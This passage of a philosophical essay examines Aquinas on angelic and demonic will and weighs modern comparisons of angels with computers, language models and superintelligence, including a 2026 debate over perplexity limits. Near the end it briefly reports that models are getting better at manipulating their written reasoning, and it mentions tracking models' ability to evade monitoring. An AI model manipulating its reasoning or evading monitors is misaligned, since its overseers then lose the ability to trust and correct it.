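The devil could do this while fully knowing that he should not. In *The Angelic Will*, another chapter of his survey of Thomist thought, Garrigou-Lagrange reports Scotus's view that a will can sin without any error or inattention in the intellect. Scotus therefore rejects the claim that a wrong choice requires a failure of knowledge or a disturbance by passion, whereas Aquinas keeps the claim but adds inattention as another possible cause.

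Scotus combined Anselm's pair of inclinations with Peter John Olivi's idea that a person choosing one thing has, at that moment, the power to choose the opposite. He imagined a will that exists for a single instant, with no earlier time to deliberate and no later time to change its mind. If it chooses freely, it must be able to choose otherwise in that same instant. This account of freedom fits angels well, since they do not need time to choose.

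Garrigou-Lagrange objects that nobody can will anything without judging it, here and now, to be the better option. He thinks that if the intellect does not direct the choice, nothing explains how the choice comes about. Scotus need not accept this. His devil had a reason for what he did, which was that happiness was good for him, even though he did not judge this to be the better course. Hoffmann and Michon defend Aquinas in much the same way, arguing that a reason for a choice does not have to rule out every alternative.

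The two sides are therefore closer than their labels suggest. Hoffmann concludes that every thinker he studied from the 1220s to the 1320s held, or at least implicitly conceded, that knowledge alone cannot fully explain a free choice. They disagreed more about whether anyone can do wrong in full awareness of what she is doing. Most denied it, because they thought the sinner's thinking also goes wrong.

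Hause doubts that all scholastic thinkers regarded an evil choice as beyond explanation. John of Pouilly, an intellectualist of the early fourteenth century, attributed such a choice to negligence. Hoffmann had already argued that this negligence has no proper cause and is therefore unexplained. Hause objects that Pouilly believed he had explained it by causes that produce negligence incidentally. Hause may be right about what Pouilly believed, but calling the devil negligent does not explain why another angel with the same advantages was careful.

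### Why an angel never changes its mind

Aristotle thought that people become vicious through repeated bad actions, but in the Christian story a single decision made some angels bad for ever. In an article of the *Summa*, *Whether the will of the demons is obstinate in evil*, Aquinas looks for the cause of this permanence in the nature of angels rather than in the seriousness of their sin, because human beings can obtain forgiveness for any sin, however grave, before they die.

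Aquinas argues that the will holds on to things in the same way that the intellect grasps them. Human reason moves from one consideration to another and can reach opposite conclusions, so a human will can let go of what it has chosen. A traveller, for example, may turn back halfway because she thinks of something she had overlooked. An angel grasps things immovably, as people grasp first principles, which nobody reconsiders. It is free to choose either way beforehand, but once it has chosen it has nothing to reconsider, so its will stays fixed.

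The same argument explains why the good angels can no longer fall. Origen had taught that every created will, except that of Christ's soul, can always turn to good or evil. Aquinas answers that nobody in heaven would then be truly happy, because true happiness has to be secure. He also considers the objection that God's mercy is greater than the demons' malice, and replies that God's mercy frees those who repent, which demons cannot do.

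This account is difficult to combine with his explanation of the sin. The devil sinned by not considering God's rule, so he had at least one thing left to consider afterwards, and he surely knows about the rule now. If considering it could change his will, his choice would not be permanent. If it could not, his will does not simply follow what his intellect grasps. Aquinas himself says that the devil still wants what he wanted, though he no longer believes he can get it, like a man who has lost the power to commit a murder and wishes he had done it.

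Aquinas could answer that the devil chose a final goal, and that a final goal affects how one sees everything else. If the devil's goal is to owe his happiness to nobody, he sees God's rule only as an obstacle, however clearly he understands it. This would explain why further thought doesn't change his mind. But it would also mean that he stays fixed in his choice more because of what he wants than because of how he knows.

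The timing of the fall is also a problem. Aquinas holds that no angel could sin in the first instant of its existence, because whatever a thing does as it begins to exist comes from its maker. A leg deformed from birth, for example, limps because of whatever deformed it. God cannot cause sin, so every angel's first act was good, and the devil sinned in his second. Aquinas says that all the angels earned happiness by their first act, and that some then forfeited it. If an angel never turns back from a free choice, it is unclear how any could sin after choosing well. Aquinas might reply that the first act was a natural movement towards good and not yet a full choice, but then it is hard to see how it earned happiness.

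Aquinas's explanation of why demons persist in evil changed over the years. Braekman (2023), in *Obstinacy in Suárez's Demonology*, reports Hoffmann's finding that Aquinas's early commentary on Lombard attributes their obstinacy to external causes, while the *Summa* explains it psychologically. In *On Evil*, Aquinas combines the two explanations and adds that God does not grant demons the grace they would need to turn back.

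Scotus rejects the psychological explanation. If the intellect does not determine the will, an angel could grasp something immovably and still change what it wills. According to Garrigou-Lagrange, Scotus held that the demons' first sin was not irrevocable. They sinned several times, and their state became permanent only because God decreed that after a certain number of mortal sins he would no longer offer them the grace of conversion.

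Anselm's devil cannot recover justice by himself, because it was a gift that he threw away. For Scotus, the inclination to justice is one of the will's two inclinations and belongs to its freedom, so a demon still has it. According to Braekman, Francisco Suárez reports that Scotus thought a demon's will remains whole after the fall, and that Scotus and Durandus both denied that demons have to sin in everything they do. Suárez reads Scotus as saying that demons persist in evil out of intense malice but keep the power to will something good.

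Suárez inferred from the demons' endless punishment that they cannot repent. God, by a fixed rule of mercy, forgives everyone who truly repents. Since the demons' punishment will never end, God will never forgive them, and so they will never repent. This follows if one accepts what Christians believed about hell, but it does not explain what prevents the demons from repenting. In the *Summa*, Aquinas attributes their inability to their own way of knowing. Scotus leaves them freer, but must then explain why a merciful God would refuse help to creatures who could still use it.

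## Published comparisons of angels with computers and AI

Several modern writers have compared Aquinas's angels with machines. Early comparisons were with desktop computers, and later ones with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some writers point out similarities, while others use angels to show what the machines lack.

### Speed, storage and networks

In *Certain Angelic Characteristics of Computers* (1993), Howard Kainz wondered why some professors became so absorbed in their computers that they lost sight of their work. Kainz, who had written a master's thesis on Aquinas's angels in the 1960s, thought computers attracted people for the same reasons that angels had fascinated medieval philosophers. He listed five shared qualities: speed, doing several tasks at once, instant communication, vast storage, and the ability of a new version of a program to do everything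 the old versions did.

He puts speed first among these likenesses, writing that angelic thinking was so much faster than human thinking that it was practically instantaneous. This is the weakest of the likenesses, because Aquinas claimed that angels do not reason at all.

The comparison with multitasking has a similar problem. Kainz imagines an angel contemplating God as its main task while it guards cities and helps the dying in the background. Aquinas allowed this only because one act is directed to the other, as an angel's care for people is directed to God. A computer's simultaneous tasks can be unrelated, such as printing a letter and copying photographs.

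In *Artificial Intelligence and Angelology*, a paper for the 1998 World Congress of Philosophy, Kainz matches eleven features of computers with features of angels. For example, he compares read-only memory (ROM), the chip that holds a computer's permanent routines for handling input and output, to the knowledge an angel has of itself from its creation. Both are present from the start and do not change later. But ROM holds instructions for a processor to follow, whereas an angel's knowledge of itself is already an act of understanding.

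He compares the species by which an angel knows other things to an operating system that the manufacturer installs before shipping the computer. This is closer to Aquinas's theory, in which God equips each angel's mind in advance. However, an operating system only enables a computer to receive information later, whereas Aquinas's angel can know Fido without receiving anything from him.

Kainz likens an angel's capacity to receive knowledge to random-access memory (RAM), the working memory into which a computer loads programs and data. The comparison is backwards, because adding RAM makes a computer more powerful. By his own account, the lower angels have the greater capacity to receive, since they have less to begin with. In the same passage he writes that lower angels receive species from other angels, but later in the paper he correctly reports Aquinas's view that they do not.

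Kainz compares the ranks of angels, through which illumination passes down, to a network in which a message passes through a chain of servers to a user. But a server can forward messages in either direction without understanding them, whereas a higher angel understands what it teaches better than its pupil does and never learns from the pupil.

Kainz offers these parallels as suggestive and does not conclude that computers think. The parallels wouldn't support that conclusion, because most of them concern tasks that angels and computers both perform, such as storing information or passing it on. Storing information doesn't require thought, since a filing cabinet can do it.

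### Whether a faster machine could know as angels do

Kainz admitted that computers work step by step and angels do not. He suggested that the gap would be smaller if angels contained some kind of matter and reasoned, a view he attributed to Duns Scotus. Jude Chua (2001), in *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology*, replied that nothing could close the gap.

Chua first denies that angels contain matter, using Aquinas's argument that understanding excludes matter of every kind. He then argues that an angel sees a conclusion in its principle, whereas a computer reaches it through a sequence of operations. A faster computer finishes the sequence sooner but does not perform a different kind of act. The same is true of a person with computer chips implanted in the brain, whose thinking would be "Better, faster, but ultimately sequential".

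This is a good answer to Kainz's emphasis on speed, but its weak point is the assumption that a machine that works in sequence could only *know* in sequence. A processor's operations are not pieces of knowledge, and neither are the firings of nerve cells in someone who sees that a whole is greater than its part. Chua accepts that people know such principles at once, without investigation. If many physical events can underlie a single act of knowing in a human being, working in sequence does not rule out such an act in a computer.

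Chua uses Aquinas's argument about matter only to settle what angels are made of, but it would also give him a stronger case against computers. If nothing material can understand, a computer does not understand at all and does not belong on the same scale as humans and angels. This conclusion depends on Aquinas's theory of knowledge.

Chua thinks that people, unlike computers, can partly close the gap between themselves and the angels through grace. He recommends the gifts of the Holy Spirit, especially understanding, knowledge and wisdom, which in Catholic teaching let a person judge spiritual matters without reasoning about them. Receiving these gifts fully requires a long purification from faults such as spiritual pride.

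### A theory of mind that fits angels

Dhananjay Jagannathan (2024), in *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence*, began from a worry about his own opinions. He doubted that current AI had real intelligence, but suspected that he was assuming that only humans and similar creatures can have minds. He had just taught a seminar in which students read Aquinas on angels, followed by philosophical papers on AI from the 1980s and 1990s, and he thought angels offered a way to avoid the prejudice. The journal Public Discourse reprinted his essay without substantive changes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

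1. A fair theory of mind must not assume that only creatures like us can have minds.
2. Angels, as Aquinas describes them, have minds but no bodies, so a theory that covers them does not make this assumption.
3. Aquinas's theory covers both angels and humans. It treats having a mind as freedom from material limits, which takes two forms: an intellect that can grasp the nature of anything intelligible, and a will that sets its own goals.
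4. A language model does not aim to grasp the world. It only combines what people have said about the world.
5. A language model has no purposes of its own.
6. A language model therefore has neither intellect nor will.

He compares a model's answers to an echo in a cave, which nobody mistakes for rocks speaking. He suggests that people are tempted to see purposes in a model because they cannot see how it works.

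The argument removes a prejudice in favour of flesh and blood, but "freedom from material limits" can mean two things. It might mean that understanding is not a physical activity, as Aquinas thought. No computer could then understand anything, however it behaved, but that conclusion would depend on Aquinas's argument about matter. Or it might mean only that a mind can think beyond what is in front of it and is not controlled by every physical influence. A machine might be free in this sense, and someone would have to examine machines to find out. Jagannathan seems to hold a position between these two, since he says that human intelligence depends on the body but that its operations are free of material limitation.

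An echo only repeats, so it is a poor comparison for a system that can answer a question nobody has asked before. Jagannathan could reply that a new combination of old sentences is still only a combination. That may be right, but it needs an argument about what happens inside the model, which the comparison to an echo doesn't provide.

Jagannathan's premise that minds set their own goals, which "are not simply given to us", also needs more support. In Aquinas's theory, God gave angels and human beings the goal of happiness, and they cannot help wanting it, so a goal can come from a maker and still belong to a mind. Aquinas's test for a will is whether something can understand what makes things good and judge particular things accordingly. To show that a language model has no will, Jagannathan would have to show that it fails this test. If the model has no intellect, it does fail, so the claim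 about the will adds little to the claim about the intellect.

Edward Feser's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) replies to an article in *Nature* that claimed clear evidence of human-level intelligence in AI. Feser separates two easily confused questions: what it would be for a machine to be intelligent, and how anyone could tell that it was. Aquinas's account of angels can help with the first question because it shows what a theory of mind must cover to apply beyond human beings. It helps less with the second because there are no observations of angels' behaviour to compare with a machine's.

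### Whether anything in a model's answer is discursive

Jagannathan draws on a letter to students by Joe Moran, a professor of English and cultural history. Moran describes how people came to associate instant electronic communication with the wordless communion of angels. He tells his students that they are not angels and have to find their meaning slowly, one word at a time. He adds that a computer cannot do this for them because it is too much like an angel.

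Jagannathan agrees that writing is slow and discursive. Someone writing a letter chooses each word, sees more of the subject as she goes on, and changes course. ChatGPT can almost instantly produce a text that looks like a letter, but he says "there is nothing truly discursive in what it does".

Jagannathan connects this with Aquinas's view that angels do not really speak to people. When Gabriel tells Mary not to be afraid, he produces sounds that resemble speech so that she can grasp something purely intelligible. Jagannathan finds the same kind of imitation in a chatbot's output. But Gabriel understands what he wants Mary to know, so imitating speech does not by itself show that a chatbot lacks understanding.

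The claim that a model does nothing discursive was doubtful even in December 2024. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Murray Shanahan (2025) explains that a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token separately, based on the conversation so far, including what it has just written, so even an answer that appears in a moment is produced in stages.

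A parrot can say words in order without reasoning. But some models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. If asked for the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 50 and 60 degrees, such a model writes that 50 and 60 make 110, and then that 180 minus 110 leaves 70. If someone changed the 110 to 120 before the model continued, it would probably write 60, because the later step depends on the earlier one, as a conclusion depends on a premise.

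These steps can also take a long time, which makes the process very different from summoning a complete answer in a moment. Alexander Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that in September 2026, OpenAI used about ten thousand AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The agents produced 2.7 million messages over 88 hours before they had a proof.

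By Aquinas's definition, though, discursive *knowledge* requires that knowing one thing cause someone to know another. A model's steps have the right order and dependence, at least when the written steps affect the answer, which they do not always do. Whether the steps amount to discursive knowledge depends on whether the model knows anything. Jagannathan can still say that it does not, but he would then be relying on his premise that it fails to grasp the world, and could no longer cite the absence of steps as separate evidence.

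The written steps also count against Moran's comparison. If a machine has to work out the angle before stating it, it is doing what Aquinas thought humans, but not angels, have to do.

### Bodiless, but made of matter

Shanahan mentions Aquinas in a single sentence of a paper on whether any idea of consciousness could apply to a chatbot. He observes that people in many cultures have found it easy to imagine minds without bodies. Western philosophers today give little attention to such minds, but Aquinas examined the idea of an angel in philosophical detail. Shanahan thinks that bodiless, mind-like things deserve such study again now that they are part of everyday life.

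He calls language models disembodied because they do not perceive and act, moment by moment, through a single body in a world they share with others. He does not call them immaterial, since they run on physical computers.

Shanahan therefore needs to assume very little about angels. He uses them as a precedent for asking odd questions about minds, and someone who thinks angels are impossible can still follow that precedent. But he could not borrow many of Aquinas's answers, because much of Aquinas's theory assumes that nothing bodily can affect an angel, whereas people put text into a language model by physical means.

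Despite this difference, a computer resembles Aquinas's angels in one way. It can stop for any length of time between two tokens without changing the rest of the answer, whereas a child catching a ball cannot pause, because the ball keeps moving. The thoughts of Aquinas's angels also follow one another without being timed by the movements of bodies. Shanahan doesn't make this comparison, and it has limits, since a computer takes measurable time to produce each token, while a single act of an angel's understanding has no earlier and later parts.

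### Angels and AI as mirrors

Pim Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, compares AI with angels to learn about human beings. Like Perler, whom he quotes, he thinks medieval writers used angels to work out what is special about humans. People saw in angels a better version of their own minds, and Haselager cites Aquinas, who described angelic knowing as perfect and human knowing as imperfect.

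He argues that AI is a different kind of mirror. It outperforms the best human experts in some fields but does not understand what its conclusions are about. Seeing cleverness without understanding should make people less proud of being the cleverest species. In his view, humanity already knows that war and poverty are bad but lacks the capacity to act on that knowledge with consistent empathy.

His evidence that AI does not understand comes from chatbots of about 2020. He told one, called Kuki, that he had lost control over his fingers, and it suggested that he look for them on a hand. His other main example comes from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who gave the language model GPT-3 a story about a lawyer with stained suit trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer wears the bathing suit to court.

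Haselager concedes that such mistakes will become rarer, but he thinks they remain useful because they show that language models put words together according to how often those words occur together. Kuki's remark about fingers is not evidence about language models, because Kuki's developer wrote most of its replies by hand as rules. GPT-3 is a better example, but its mistakes cannot show that a later model without them also fails to understand. To show this, Haselager needs the general claim that no system built on patterns in words can understand them, and he gives little argument for it. He does allow that scientists may one day explain understanding and build it into a machine.

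Haselager's comparison with angels is also hard to reconcile with his view that understanding and feeling are closely connected. He says that a parrot understands more than a chatbot because it knows what hunger is like and that peanuts taste good. An angel has never felt hunger or tasted food, yet on Aquinas's account it understands more than any human being. If Haselager takes the comparison seriously, he cannot infer a lack of understanding from a lack of feeling alone. He could reply that angels are imaginary and that every real mind feels something, but he would then need evidence about real minds, and the comparison with angels would no longer support his argument.

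### Above the human, or outside it

Gamburd, a mathematician, fears that people will come to accept mathematical results that nobody understands. The Navier–Stokes proof prompted his essay. A computer had checked the proof, but when he wrote the essay, twelve days after the proof's release, nobody had publicly said they had read all 166 pages. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows someone why a statement is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain that the statement is true. He expects machines to produce proofs that no human could follow in a lifetime.

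Gamburd compares this future with the Middle Ages. Aquinas distinguished truths about God that reason can reach from truths beyond reason, which people accept on authority. Gamburd calls a mathematical statement "revealed" if people likewise accept it as certified but cannot comprehend it. In what he calls a "Middle Ages in reverse", knowledge would again come from an authority that is not human, and experts would again interpret it for everyone else. But medieval people believed that their authority was a higher mind, a judge who had reasons and whom they could petition, whereas he thinks a machine has no reasons to give.

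This is why Gamburd calls AI "subhuman superintelligence". The phrase combines two contrasts that he takes from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, one between human beings and whatever lacks their moral values and culture, and the other between limited human beings and whatever surpasses them. Gamburd says a machine falls short of people in the first respect and exceeds them in the second.

In Aquinas's ranking of minds, a more powerful intellect always belongs to a nobler kind of being, so the ranking has no place for a machine that is more capable than humans but not nobler. The nearest medieval equivalent is a demon, which is cleverer than any human and has a bad will. But even a demon understands what it knows and has reasons, however bad, for what it does.

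Gamburd's contrast depends on his belief that the machine understands nothing. If nobody could follow the machine's proofs, that would not show he is right, since a lower angel cannot follow a higher angel's thoughts unaided. A lower angel might find the output of both a far superior mind and a mindless machine incomprehensible.

The comparison with angels does make Gamburd's worry clearer. Aquinas's higher angels, being good, teach lower ones everything they know. Gamburd argues that nothing in the way companies train these systems favours proofs that people can read, since the reward comes from a program that checks whether the proof is correct. This worry applies whether or not the machine understands its proofs, because even a machine that understood them perfectly might have no reason to explain them.

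Michael Pakaluk (2026) applies the word "superintelligence" to angels in *La superinteligencia y el Verbo*, the Spanish version of a column published in December. Commentators use the word for an AI that reasons, or seems to reason, better than the cleverest human being. Pakaluk says Catholics believe that a multitude of angels fills the distance between human and divine intelligence, and that each is superintelligent in relation to those below it.

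This makes superintelligence a relation between two minds. The highest angel would be superintelligent compared with all the others, and every angel would be superintelligent compared with humans. The remark fits Aquinas's view that no two angels are equal. It also suggests that a mind far above ours might still be far from the top of the possible range.

Pakaluk denies that AI belongs anywhere on this scale. He says that the machine is not thinking, and that strictly speaking there is no single machine that could think, since one request from a user may go to a computer in Virginia and the next to one in Oregon. The model that both computers run is a set of numbers that can do nothing by itself. He attributes any reasoning it displays to people who reasoned and put their reasoning into human language.

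The point about Virginia and Oregon shows that "the model" is not a single thinker in the way an angel is, but it leaves open whether either computer thinks while it is running. The point about human language proves less than Pakaluk wants, because an angel, his own example of a superior mind, also depends on what it has received. An angel has all its natural knowledge through likenesses from God, and nobody concludes that God does the angel's thinking. The angel's likenesses do come from the maker of the things it knows, while a language model learns from what people have written about them. But this difference concerns how good the source is, not whether a mind that depends on a source can think.

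Pakaluk mainly asks how the highest intelligence of all would speak if it used human language. He answers that it would use everyday images, say a great deal in few words, and not worry about being misunderstood. He finds this way of speaking in the sayings of Jesus and contrasts it with the wordy, predictable prose of chatbots.

### What each comparison has to assume

Kainz and Moran liken computers to angels, while Chua and Pakaluk stress the differences. These views do not always conflict. Kainz compares the jobs that angels and computers do, and Chua compares how they do them, so a computer could resemble an angel in its uses without having anything like an angel's knowledge.

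The writers who deny that machines understand do not get that claim from the theory of angels alone. Aquinas can supply a standard for understanding, such as grasping the natures of things, but we would have to examine language models to tell whether they meet it. Only his argument that nothing material can understand would avoid this step, since it would rule out understanding in every possible computer. None of these writers openly rests a case against computers on that argument, though Jagannathan comes close.

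| Writer | Use of the comparison | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Kainz | Likeness | Two things are alike if they do similar jobs, even by different means |
| Chua | Contrast | A machine that works in sequence could only know in sequence |
| Jagannathan | Likeness in outward speech, contrast in mind | Combining what people have said is not a way of grasping the world |
| Haselager | Angels resemble human minds, and AI shows what such minds have besides cleverness | A system built on patterns in words cannot understand them |
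| Shanahan | Precedent for studying bodiless minds | The idea of a bodiless mind is worth examining even if no mind is immaterial |
| Gamburd | Contrast with medieval religious authority, not with angels in particular | The machine has no understanding and no reasons to give |
| Pakaluk | Contrast | Reasoning learned from human language is not the machine's own |

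## Where the angelic picture fits superintelligence and where it does not

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning in his 2014 book of that name, defining it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He left open what such an intellect would be made of and whether it would be conscious, so both an angel and a machine without experiences could qualify.

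Aquinas's angel qualifies as a superintelligence. It cannot foresee free choices or see private thoughts, but neither can people, and it guesses at both better than they do. A stricter definition might exclude it. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) describes superintelligence as surpassing human cognition in *every* domain, and on Cory's account an angel would not know what a symphony sounds like because it has no ears.

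### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could fit a thousand years of thinking into one working day. *Collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any mind or group that exists now. *Quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee would not discover that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, even with a thousand years or a thousand other chimpanzees to help.

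Speed does not describe an angel, which sees a conclusion without taking the steps that a faster mind would hurry through.

The nine orders of angels look more like a collective, but together they know no more about nature than the highest angel knows alone. This is because higher angels teach those below them and learn from them only what the lower angels are thinking or want.

The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did pool their work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. The groups tried different approaches, and the researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group of about 10,000 agents that found the solution.

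The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 40 tokens a second, roughly ten times the speed of ordinary speech. At that speed, a single agent would have needed about a century. Quality mattered as well as numbers and speed, since OpenAI attempted the problem partly because its new model was much better than earlier ones.

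Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, only quality superintelligence fits an angel. But Bostrom defines quality by what a mind can achieve, while Aquinas describes how an angel knows. A machine could surpass people as far as people surpass chimpanzees and still learn everything from data and reason step by step. An angel whose only likeness was of dogs would know in the angelic way, but it would be superintelligent only about dogs.

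Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, because any of them could do the research needed to build better minds. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to do more and more of the work of developing its successors. Angels could not do this, because they create nothing, and Aquinas held that an angel cannot rise to a higher nature without ceasing to be itself.

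### Angel and machine, feature by feature

The table compares an angel, as Aquinas describes it, with the leading AI models of 2026.

| Feature | Angel | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Likenesses from God, who also makes the things known | Text and other data, followed by practice on tasks with rewards |
| Steps in thinking | None | Many, some of them written out |
| Error | Only when it judges beyond what it naturally knows | Possible on any subject, even on easy questions |
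| Learning | Nothing to learn about nature; God or a higher angel can reveal other truths | Long training, plus whatever it reads while working |
| Copying | Impossible, because each angel is the only one of its kind | Routine |
| Time and energy | A single act takes no time and tires nothing | Hours or days of computing for a hard problem |
| Limits | Future free choices, private thoughts, God's free decisions | Weaker where nobody can easily check the answer |
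| Openness to inspection | Other angels see its nature but not its choices | Engineers can see every number but cannot interpret most of them |

Both angels and AI models get much of their knowledge from a maker before they start work. But God knows exactly what he gives an angel, while AI developers are sometimes surprised by their results. They repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed".

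It can also be hard to tell where a model's abilities came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, on problems closely related to OpenAI's result. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster raised concerns that private material from Codex might have contributed to that result. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it. It said anonymised data from their use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

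Aquinas's view that matter makes it possible to have many things of one kind fits AI well, but it groups AI with material things rather than angels, since copies of a model consist of the same numbers on different chips. Partway through the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI moved its agents to a newly trained version of the model, whereas an angel could not change its nature in the middle of a task and carry on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to visions of AI as something like a separate species. Angels are an extreme case of what the paper objects to, since Aquinas held that each angel is a species of its own.

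The machine's proof was also expensive. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted, which the programmer Simon Willison priced at $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes proof alone would have cost about $6.5 million, though nobody outside the company knows what the newer model costs to run. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it then took 17 hours. An angel would not need this check, because it would see at once both that the theorem is true and why.

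In Aquinas's account, even a fallen angel errs only about what lies beyond its natural knowledge, but an AI model can fail at something well within its abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The best five were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and closely related versions of each task. The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks, because it was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

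Unlike an angel's limits, which depend on the subject matter, a model's depend more on whether someone can check its answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected every paper. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports similar results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

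One cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Pachocki agrees that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Angels have no such gap between abilities, because they do not get their knowledge through trial and correction. These results also suggest that, despite its success in mathematics, AI did not yet meet Bostrom's definition in late 2026, since judging arguments and choosing what to investigate are surely domains of interest.

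Angels and models are also hard to read in different ways. An angel keeps its thoughts private by its will, whereas engineers can watch every calculation inside a model but cannot say what most of the numbers mean. Engineers have therefore relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Models have also become much smarter when they answer without writing out any reasoning.

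Even a model that answers immediately makes a long series of calculations. So although a more powerful mind that needs fewer written steps sounds a little like an angel, more of its working may simply be hidden.

### Whether minds form a single ladder

Aquinas ranked all minds in one order, with humans at the bottom. A recent proposal to restrain AI also assumes that minds can be ranked. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". AI companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

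The metric OpenAI suggested is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called "loss".

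Pachocki (2026) points out in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A computer could store a thousand-token text in about 1,000 bits (ones and zeros) using the first of these models, but would need about 2,000 using the second.

Lossless text compression is the closest modern parallel to Aquinas's claim that higher angels know things in equal detail through fewer likenesses. A better model can encode the same text in a shorter code without losing a word, but only because the model itself contains a vast number of separate parts. The parallel therefore does not show how an angel's likeness could contain so much detail without having parts.

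Perplexity is a flawed way to rank models because it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this objection in his December reply to OpenAI (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). His examples, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), compare perplexity with scores that combine many abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores 137 against o3's 149. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5.

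The results over time are also uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. But Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. OpenAI measured this loss on a sample of its own code, and loss on other kinds of text might have fallen at a different rate.

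Kaplan also objected that a company could worsen its models' perplexity without making them less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that could never produce the letter Z might still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. They still support a limit on perplexity as one measure among several, because it would slow progress at least for a while. Ivanov roughly estimates the slowdown in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models that anyone can download, those with equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

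Perplexity is even less suitable for comparing AI with people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even quite small language models predicted the next token better than people did. On this measure, AI overtook humans years before it could do most of their work. Pachocki proposes perplexity, alongside other measurements, for comparing models with one another, and says in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence".

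Angels would not fit on this scale either. Suppose an angel had to predict each word of a letter from Agnes to her brother. It would do better than any neighbour because it knows her habits and his illness. But Agnes chooses her words freely, and no angel can be certain of a free choice in advance. Aquinas thought no two angels were equal, yet they might all get similar scores, because the test would focus on choices none of them could fully know. Pachocki raises the related problem that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Part of any text may be unpredictable to every reader.

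A ladder can still be a useful approximation. A later model from one company is usually better than an earlier one at most things, and a single number can show this. But in Aquinas's order, a higher mind never falls below a lower one. A machine that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but miscounts the mugs in a picture is above people in one respect and below them in another. Besides perplexity, Kaplan recommends tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A model could rank high on one of these and low on another.

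Some people deny that AI can be ranked on the same scale as human beings. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, argues that human wisdom and moral reasoning belong to the soul and are not products of computation. Even if he is right, this would not limit what machines can do. Aquinas's angels differ from humans in kind and still know far more than humans do.

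### Whether a superior mind could want anything at all

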